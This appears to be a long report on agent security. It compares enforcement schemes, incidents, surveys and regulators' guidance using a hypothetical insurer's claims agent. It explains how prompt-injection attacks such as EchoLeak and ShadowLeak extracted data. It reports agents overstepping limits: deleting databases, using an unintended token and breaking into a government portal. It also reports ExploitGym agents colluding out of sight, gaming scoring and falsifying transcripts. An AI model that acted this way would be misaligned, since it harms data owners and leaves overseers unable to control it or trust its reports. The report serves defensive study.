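Overall, FIDES's task completion rate was 30 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's, a relative fall of 37%. In banking the gap was 46 points, so an insurer whose agent makes payments could see a drop of more than 30 points. Many of the banking failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. For example, some tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

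Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agent gets no human approvals, while the ordinary agent acts as if a person had approved everything. In their own test with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to stop at every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

The new system, Prudentia, raised this to 59.1% by telling the planning model about the policies and making it justify opening a variable. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about half as many approvals as FIDES, which completed 75.7%.

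The fair comparison depends on what the organisation would do without labels. If the insurer would otherwise require a clerk to approve every payment, labels let the agent do more by itself. But this insurer's claims agent currently pays without asking anyone, so labels would reduce the work it completes.

The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent under the FIDES policy and under a policy based on the provenance of data. Both policies kept the attack success rate below 1%, but the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the provenance-based policy.

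Better planning, better policies and stronger models have therefore narrowed the gap, but it can still reach 40 points with an older model, as the CaMeL results for GPT-4.1 show.

### Rules for each tool call

An organisation can also write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. The claims agent's rules might allow payments only to accounts on record. A checker guarantees that a call that breaks a rule never runs, provided that every call passes through the checker and the rules are right.

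*Progent* (2025) is a system of this kind. Its AgentDojo test combined general rules, such as always allowing harmless read-only tools, with rules that GPT-4o wrote for each task and updated as the agent worked. A later version reports that automatically written rules held attack success rates to 1.0% on AgentDojo and 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, while manual rules reduced them to zero. That version also checks whether each update narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and requires approval before widening them. Without that check, a model that had read an attacker's text might relax its own rules.

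Strict rules can block ordinary business. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, using 20 banking cases with each of two recent models. No attacks succeeded with or without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attackers, but it also reduced completed work from 100% to 80% because its list of approved payees did not include a legitimate new one. The claims agent would have the same problem with a clinic that the insurer had never paid.

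In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the rules for what an agent may do from its normal behaviour. Their system records harmless runs, groups similar inputs and turns each group into a pattern. It also records which tools follow which and blocks any sequence it has not recorded.

The researchers tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. After learning from 60 runs of each, it caught 18 of 20 bad inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. Another six harmless runs failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, which the system also flagged.

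These results provide little evidence about skilled attackers. The published examples of bad inputs for the research assistant include a malformed email address and a year in the future, which ordinary input checks would also catch. The approach also assumes that nobody attacks the agent while it is learning.

### Narrowing authority as agents delegate

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent has a scope

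S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that it may not combine in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway calculates the new scope from the first agent's scope and the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent can do only what both scopes allow, and every prohibition from either scope applies. If the claims agent hands an invoice to an agent whose role is to read documents, that agent can't approve a payment, even if the invoice contains instructions to approve one.

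Muruaga proves two theorems. The first is that the resources an agent can use never increase from one delegation to the next, provided that each agent also inherits the budget already spent. The resources may stay the same, so delegation doesn't automatically make a system safer. The theorem also covers an agent's permissions, not its influence over other agents. A compromised document reader could still influence the claims agent, which has wider permissions, by putting a false statement in its reply.

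The second theorem is that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It assumes that every prohibited outcome requires a pair of actions, that X contains at least one such pair for each outcome, and that the gateway checks actions one at a time. Prohibited sequences can also be longer than two actions.

The main experiment comes close to the assumption behind a capability review. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of relying on an injection to succeed. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 609 task-attack combinations from AgentDojo.

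| Type of attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the limits. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as one the task needed. The other four deleted files, an action the list of prohibited pairs did not cover.

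In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Progent did about as well as the gateway in a matched comparison on banking and office tasks, and no attacks succeeded against either system.

The prohibitions apply to one session at a time. If the insurer forbade the claims agent to change bank details and approve a payment in the same session, an attacker could send two emails to have the agent take the two actions in separate sessions. Muruaga tested a split attack like this, and it succeeded. The insurer would need a limit that outlasts the session, such as a two-week delay before the payment service accepts a changed account.

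### Permissions that run out

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and lending it others for a limited time. The owner sets the most the agent may borrow, and a ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of permissions outright. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

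The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum covers the borrowed permissions. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, while h rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. The planning model sees these costs and can return a permission early.

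In the worked example, a coding agent reads a program for six minutes, then borrows permission to change it for another six. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. Later, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to eight private code repositories, but the ceiling stops it from publishing their contents.

The system guarantees that the agent never holds a forbidden combination and that the budget limits how much extra authority the agent holds and for how long. These guarantees hold even if the model ignores the costs. They require that labels are correct, permanent permissions stay within the ceiling, access is withdrawn promptly, and every route to a tool passes through the program that issues permissions. Parkinson and colleagues consider the last condition the most demanding, because a tool may have its own credentials.

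The proposal has no experimental results yet. Its example is a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody knows whether planning models would respond sensibly to the costs.

It also limits how long an agent has a permission more directly than it limits the harm the agent can do. A compromised claims agent that could approve payments for only 20 minutes could still make 100 payments of €2,000 if there were no daily cap. If the insurer adopted the Rule of Two as its upper limit, every claim would need an exception or a split session, because the claims agent needs all three properties.

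### Are the policies too hard to write?

A guarantee that a policy will be enforced does not protect against mistakes in the policy itself. When Muruaga removed one prohibited pair from the policy in an InjecAgent benchmark test, the success rate of data-theft attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. On Agent Security Bench, 60 of 400 attacks succeeded because the classification treated tools that export data as if they only wrote it.

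Automatic methods make mistakes that are easy to overlook. Abaev and colleagues publish a learned rule that, according to its caption, restricts an agent to certain text files in two folders. The rule's printed pattern also includes a third alternative, which accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces. Abaev and colleagues also found that patterns learned from only ten runs accepted almost anything.

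An organisation can write rules for the outcomes it wants to prevent rather than for every tool. Muruaga's banking setting had 13 tools but needed only five prohibited pairs and three longer sequences. An insurer could then test its rules as Muruaga did, by inserting harmful calls into a copy of the agent and checking which ones get through. This would catch a missing pair or an overly broad pattern before an attacker did, but it would not reveal an outcome that nobody had thought of.

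### Do approval requests tire reviewers?

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent requests start approving them without thinking.

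Labels can reduce approval requests because actions that already comply with the policy don't need approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 32 when the researchers added label policies and 19 with FIDES. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and vote on websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack.

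Prudentia can also have a person vouch for a piece of text once. If an email contains ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one, but a reviewer who misses a hidden instruction approves that too. For the claims agent, separate approval of each change to bank details would be safer.

The person who approves an agent's actions is the least tested part of these systems. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, and Muruaga simulated approval, so neither measured how often a tired clerk would approve an attack.

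Better approval requests might help. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the explanation in each request from facts held by the trusted system, because an attacker may control the agent's account of what it is doing. Muruaga's gateway ties each approval to a single action and its exact details, so an attacker can't reuse a clerk's approval of a €90 payment for one of €2,000.

### What if the permitted action is the harmful one?

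Limits on combinations do little to stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded, even with the complete list of prohibited pairs. Muruaga leaves it to other systems to check the details of individual calls.

Separating data from instructions leaves a similar gap. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary without affecting which tools the agent calls. A false invoice is a simpler example, because the agent can pay it while following its plan exactly, reading the amount in the permitted form and using the account on record.

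The insurer could require trusted data for the amount as well, but then it could not pay any claim automatically, because the amount always comes from a claimant or a clinic. It still needs monitoring to catch false claims and a daily cap in the payment service to limit the loss from those it misses.

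## Incidents and surveys: what deployed agents can reach and what has gone wrong

Researchers know what an agent in their experiment can do because they choose its tools and credentials, but organisations that deploy agents may not know what theirs can do. In several of the incidents below, the people responsible discovered what an agent or its credentials could do only when something went wrong. A capability register would have clearly shown the risk of some of these incidents, but others depended on a route that a plain list of tools leaves out.

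### EchoLeak: a way out that was not a tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from their emails and files, and it can read whatever that employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked.

The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. It followed the attacker's instructions and added an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

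Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. It also refused to load images from unapproved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the attacker could send the data through Teams.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer, so the case shows only what was possible. At worst, the agent could have disclosed confidential material from anything the employee could open. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Specialists with a standard scoring system can therefore disagree even about a well-documented case.

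A register of Copilot's tools would not have shown the danger. Copilot read strangers' emails and private files but couldn't send email on its own, so it would have seemed to lack the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta, a way to send data out. The program that displayed its answers provided one. To find it, a reviewer would have had to record what happens to the agent's output after the model writes it, and treat each approved web address as a capability, as Anthropic's engineers came to do.

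A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent look up sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. The request came from the agent's servers, so it might not have appeared in the network records of the victim's employer. An organisation that uses a hosted agent therefore needs to know what the supplier logs.

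### Salesloft Drift: the credentials without the agent

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce, by giving it OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act inside another without a password. In August 2025 an attacker stole these tokens and used them to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

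*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the attacker then searched the exported data, which included support cases, for passwords and keys to other cloud services. A customer who had pasted a password into a support request could therefore lose data from a system that was never connected to Drift.

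The tokens worked without the language model or its harness, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the model. Neither a better injection filter nor a limit in the harness would have made a difference. Only Salesforce, or another service that accepted the tokens, could have enforced a limit. In one published query, the attacker requested up to 10,000 support cases. If a chat agent normally looks up one customer at a time, a cap on how many records its token can export would have restricted the theft without interfering with the agent's normal use.

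The theft began by 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with an up-to-date register could have revoked all of these tokens on the first day of the alert, but a company without one had to work out which services it had connected while the attacker might still have had access.

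### Two deleted databases

The next two cases involved no attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and it reportedly fabricated data and test results.

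The user, Jason Lemkin, had no effective limit on the agent, because the code freeze existed only as text that the model could fail to follow. An accurate register would have listed "can delete the live database" with an empty column for the enforcement point.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own account when deciding how to respond to an incident.

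The second deletion involved a credential that the company had not meant the agent to use. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in Zhao and colleagues' tests. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a fix, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the deletion took nine seconds.

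The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions at the time, according to Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*. The agent could probably have deleted anything else that PocketOS kept at Railway. This is a clear case of what Goel calls ambient authority, and a register of the credentials that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have omitted the token. A reviewer would have had to search every file the agent could open to find the token, and then test what it could do to understand the danger, because its purpose suggested something harmless.

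Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane first said three months of customers' bookings were gone. Railway later recovered the data. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command did not. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. The delay works without anyone having to know whether the cause was an attacker, a misunderstanding or a mistyped command.

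### Agents that belong to somebody else

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had given it the routine task of researching public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system*, report that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to the system.

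Accounts of what the agent obtained differ slightly. OpenAI said it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*, in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, says the agent also ran commands and retrieved login details. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that the exact method is not public.

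Australian ministers called the effects minor, largely because the government had built the portal separately from Medicare's claims, payments and patient records. Nobody had planned for this particular intruder, but the separation meant that control of the portal did not automatically give access to them. If the same server had held patients' claims, the break-in could have been a serious disclosure of medical data.

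OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government 30 days later by writing to a public mailbox. An agent that can send requests to any website can also send hostile ones, and can reach any poorly protected system that accepts them. A register at OpenAI might have described this capability as "searches the web". Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could not have listed the agent in its own register.

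Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that customers have been giving AI assistants their bank logins, and that banks struggle to tell an authorised agent from one acting against the customer's wishes. An agent with a customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can do online, even if the customer only wanted help with a budget.

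There is little evidence of harm from these agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* traces claims that some agents exceeded their instructions to a report by Axios, and quotes Morgan Stanley as saying it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But several banks have already restricted access. Citigroup forbids outside agents to log in as customers, but still gives approved services read-only access to information. Charles Schwab is building a similar connection that can retrieve balances and research but can't move money. Both approaches replace a login that allows everything with a connection that allows a few listed actions, which the bank can enforce without knowing which agent is connecting.

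### Isolated agents that found one another

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the hardest case for a capability register. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

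Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

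OpenAI had let the agents install software packages from an internal store that did not keep different users' activity separate. An agent could leave something there that other agents could see, even though OpenAI had not given them a messaging tool. Doing so required only the permissions the agent needed to install packages.

The single permission to install software packages let hundreds of agents share discoveries, divide up the work and attack a company outside the test. "Installs software packages" would have been an accurate entry in a register, and most reviewers would have found it unremarkable. A reviewer drawing Parisel's influence graph would have put arrows between all the agents that used the store only if they had known that installing a package also left traces that other agents could read. A reviewer who trusted the word "isolated" would have drawn no arrows and wrongly concluded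 that one agent could not affect another.

This complicates the distinction between what an agent has access to and how skilled its model is. A flaw in a boundary matters only if the agent, or an attacker who controls it, can find and use the flaw. Stronger models will probably find more flaws. Replacing the model may therefore increase what an agent can do in practice even if its permissions stay the same, and a register that lists only permissions would not show the change.

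Few reviewers would have predicted the agents' motive, either. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without completing the tasks. They then assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about getting past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented one. A reviewer who asked why an agent in a test would attack an outside company might well have dismissed the idea, but asking only whether the agent could do so would not have required guessing at a reason.

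Some agents also tampered with the record of their actions by making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found at least some small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An auditor therefore needs logs from the systems that receive the agent's requests, stored where the agent can't change them. For the claims agent, the payment service's record of who received money is better evidence than the agent's notes.

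Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models. But they had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse much of it. Their datasets also missed a small part of the activity. The rough totals are probably sound, but the finer percentages are less certain.

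Office agents will not necessarily behave like this. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack software, had reduced the usual safeguards and was running thousands of them at once, including a model it described as highly persistent. The insurer's claims agent has a narrower job and far fewer tools. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research. Whiteman and colleagues also report that Transluce, an AI research lab, found agents trying to break into public websites during mundane tasks as early as March 2026. Transluce found no evidence that those attempts succeeded, although its data were incomplete.

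The insurer can reasonably treat "isolated" as a claim that needs testing. The reviewer would list every service the claims agent shares with other agents, including those that seem to be only background infrastructure, such as package stores, caches and logs. Testers could then give a strong model control of a copy of the agent and ask it to escape its isolated environment. The reviewer would also work out what would happen if one boundary failed. For example, if the claims agent could secretly communicate with the treasury agent, a daily cap inside the payment service would still limit their combined payments, provided it covered both agents.

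US banks have drawn similar conclusions. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, relaying a Reuters report, says that several are separating their own agents from critical systems, shortening how long agents can work, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. Some are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. They are also testing how to keep services such as loan processing running if they have to switch an agent off.

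### What case reports can and cannot establish

EchoLeak shows that an agent without a sending tool can leak data, and the PocketOS incident shows that an agent can find and use a credential nobody meant it to have. One case is enough to show that each failure is possible, and a reviewer can check any new agent for both, however rarely they occur.

The cases can't show how often agents cause harm. The public knows about EchoLeak because researchers published it, about Replit and PocketOS because angry customers posted online, and about the Medicare portal because a prime minister announced it. A bank whose agent paid the wrong supplier might correct the payment and tell only its banking supervisor. Larger collections can't show the frequency either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* brings together 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also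 require the number of agents that did no damage.

Reports about regulated organisations' own agents are especially scarce. The Reuters report found that none of the banks had been affected by incidents like the one at Hugging Face. This is mildly reassuring, but banks have reasons not to disclose incidents, and many of their agents are new. The lessons from coding tools and office assistants apply to the claims agent to the extent that it has similar permissions and weaknesses. A forgotten token would be at least as dangerous in an insurer's files as it was at PocketOS.

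### Surveys of agents' access

Security software companies have surveyed IT and security staff about the agents they already run. Illumio, which sells tools for separating parts of a network, ran the largest survey of permissions, with 1,100 respondents. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports the results. Cequence Security, which protects applications and agents, commissioned a survey of 202 people, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

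The Cloud Security Alliance ran two more surveys for identity-security companies. Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, covers the one for Token Security, and ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* covers the one for Aembit. In all four surveys, respondents were more confident than their answers to narrower questions seemed to justify.

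| Sponsor | Respondents | General confidence | Answer to a narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 | 84% claim visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Cequence | 202 | 94% are confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents least-privilege access |
| Token Security | 418 | 68% are highly confident in their visibility into agents | 82% found previously unknown agents in the past year |
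| Aembit | 228 | 57% are moderately or highly confident that agents' access is properly scoped | 22% apply access rules to agents very consistently |

In the Cequence survey, if the same people answered both questions, at least 61% were confident that their agents had no excess access but had not applied the rule that would ensure this. The Token Security result is harder to interpret, because a company that searches carefully for unknown agents will find more of them. Finding some may mean its visibility is improving.

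Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, while instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were near the top. The answers suggest that few security teams regard such a definition as central, though companies that named two other controls may still have one. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio offers a plausible reason: defining a new agent's permissions is difficult, so companies postpone it until they understand the agent better, and then rarely return to it.

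Other survey answers cover controls that would have mattered in the incidents. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action. Most of the others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once at the start. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of respondents in the Token Security survey automatically block the action. Another 38% require a person's approval, and 24% require a log entry, which would not have saved the PocketOS database.

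Many organisations would also struggle to establish which agent did what. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that in the Aembit survey, 43% of respondents used shared or generic accounts for agents, 36% gave agents their own identities, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer. If the claims agent shared an account with three other programs, the insurer's log would show that the account had changed a policyholder's bank details, but not which program had done it.

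Unrevoked credentials are another risk. Respondents to the Cequence survey said that 31% of their agent pilots had stopped or been put on hold indefinitely, and Cequence says that many had left live credentials behind. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* gives the hypothetical example of a finance agent that can still read suppliers' bank details after the employee who set it up has left. Its requests all look normal because its token is valid, and nobody still at the company knows why the agent has it.

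### How long a compromise lasts

The surveys also estimate how quickly organisations respond, which affects the size of a loss. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Trellix, in which 600 heads of information security estimated that an insider incident takes about seven hours to detect and another eight to deal with. Most of them count AI agents as insiders. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) reports longer estimates from 400 respondents, with 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and almost a week to contain and repair the damage.

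With the shorter estimate of 15 hours, a compromised claims agent could pay out €9 million without a cap, or at most €200,000 under the daily cap of €100,000. Respondents' estimates of their own speed are rough, but the cap makes the possible loss much less sensitive to them. If detection took a day longer, the capped loss would rise by €100,000 and the uncapped loss by €14.4 million.

### How reliable the survey figures are

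Estimates of how many companies have had an incident range from 65% to 95%, mainly because each survey counted something different:

- Cequence counted agents that acted outside their intended scope, and found 65%. This includes 29% with a measurable effect on the business and 36% that caught the problem before it did damage.
- Token Security's survey also found 65%, but for any incident related to an agent.
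- Akeyless found that 67% *suspected* an agent had accessed data beyond its scope, which measures worry as much as events.
- Illumio counted any AI-related security issue or warning sign, and found three in four.
- Trellix found that 95% had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident, however minor.

Only the 29% figure from the Cequence survey is much evidence of harm, and it comes from 202 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. None of the published summaries describes a random sample, and people who already worry about agent security may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

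The sponsors also have an interest in the results, since each sells products that address the problem its survey describes. This may affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, even if the numbers are accurate. Agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the sponsors would benefit from the same finding.

Respondents have the opposite interest, because most people would rather not admit that they have lost control of their own systems. The two thirds of Cequence respondents who report that their agents run on broad standing permissions are therefore unlikely to be exaggerating. Together, the surveys suggest that many organisations have given agents more access than they can justify or trace, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have done so. The surveys do not support a precise percentage, or a comparison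 between banks, hospitals and other companies.

Respondents may also not know the answers. In the Aembit survey, 33% couldn't say how often they replaced their agents' credentials. Inspecting the settings would be better evidence than a questionnaire, and supervisors can ask for an inspection. For example, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, can ask for one from the banks, insurers and superannuation trustees whose use of AI it has reviewed.

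An organisation can do a simple version itself by comparing the permissions an agent has with those it uses. Suppose the claims agent sends email to 1,200 addresses in three months, and all but 15 are registered clinics or addresses on a policyholder's file. The insurer could then restrict the agent to those two groups and have a clerk handle the rest, which would be about one email a week. But the comparison would cover only permissions that the insurer knows about. To find something like the PocketOS token, it would also have to look for keys and passwords in the files the agent can open, and check what each key or password allows.

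## What security agencies and regulators ask for

The surveys depended on what companies chose to disclose, whereas regulators can demand evidence. Several regulators have now written about AI agents, but their documents differ in legal force. A law binds an organisation, and an authority or court can punish a breach. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's published view of how firms should meet their duties, and a firm that ignores one may have to justify its choice. A firm faces no penalty for ignoring advice. Most of the detailed official text about agents is advice, and many of the laws that apply to agents don't mention them.

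### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is general advice for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. The agencies group the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario:

- *Privilege risks* come from agents with more access than they need, and from stolen or shared credentials.
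- *Design and configuration risks* include checking permissions only at start-up. In the example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses authorisations that a customer-support agent has stored, and moves on to the agents for billing and refunds.
- *Behaviour risks* arise when an agent pursues its goal harmfully or obeys a request it should refuse. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them.
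- *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent invents a fact, for instance, and the next treats it as true.
- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can establish what caused an action, as with the payment that several agents approved in error.

In the privilege scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, so they trigger no alert.

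This scenario is a short worst-case review. The agencies give one clause to how the attacker got in and most of the rest to what the access allowed. They do not estimate how much money the attacker could move before somebody noticed, so an insurer using the scenario would have to work out that figure for its own agent.

The recommended practices are to give each agent its own identity in a trusted registry, regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and have other systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry. If all the organisation's systems refused unregistered agents and keys, an agent the organisation didn't know about could do little.

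The agencies also want systems to check permissions on every request and to issue short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, pass on authority without an expiry time and a record, or write to the logs of its own activity.

The security agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Actions that need it include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. To identify others, the organisation should classify the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

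For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve them instead of a person. This safeguard is weaker if the approving agents all read the same poisoned invoice or run on the same model, because one attack may then get all of them to approve. Many such arrangements would fail Parisel's collusion test.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The claims agent meets neither condition, since it pays out money and reads medical records. Yet much of the same document concerns privileged and high-impact actions, and its conclusion recommends that organisations start with low-risk tasks and expand step by step, which is hard to reconcile with the stricter advice. An insurer that deploys the claims agent anyway would do well to record why it departed from that advice and which limits on the agent it considered sufficient.

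The agencies are cautious because they consider current evaluation methods so immature that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. Until those methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. For threat modelling, they refer readers to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but they admit that existing catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents.

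### What Australia's financial regulator found

In late 2025 Australia's financial regulator, APRA, examined how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (retirement savings) trustees were using AI. It reported the results in an April letter to every firm it regulates (APRA, 2026). Many firms were already trialling or introducing AI for work such as claims triage and loan applications.

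The regulator was concerned about staff using AI tools outside the approved controls. Many firms lacked technical controls to prevent this and relied mainly on written policies or on detecting problems afterwards. Replit's code freeze had the same weakness. The regulator's finding concerns employees' use of AI tools, so it doesn't establish how well these firms restrict their agents.

The supervisor separately observed that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems to non-human actors, which include agents. This fits the Aembit survey's finding on shared accounts, and it is probably better evidence because the supervisor examined the firms and had no product to sell them.

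APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and how they use them. It also expects clear ownership from design to decommissioning, human involvement in high-risk decisions, strong control of privileged access, and controls over agents' workflows. The letter does not list the fields the inventory should contain or the actions that need approval.

APRA criticised boards for relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. It also found that firms checked their AI by sampling and at single points in time, which it considers unsuitable for systems that change. Few firms had continuous monitoring, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents.

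Suppliers' contracts often had no specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification. An insurer with such a contract might not learn that its supplier had replaced the model in the claims agent, and a stronger model may find routes that the old one missed.

The letter sets out how APRA expects firms to apply its existing standards, which apply whatever technology a firm uses, and creates no new rules. In it, APRA warns of stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that manage AI risks inadequately.

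### Singapore: from broad expectations to single actions

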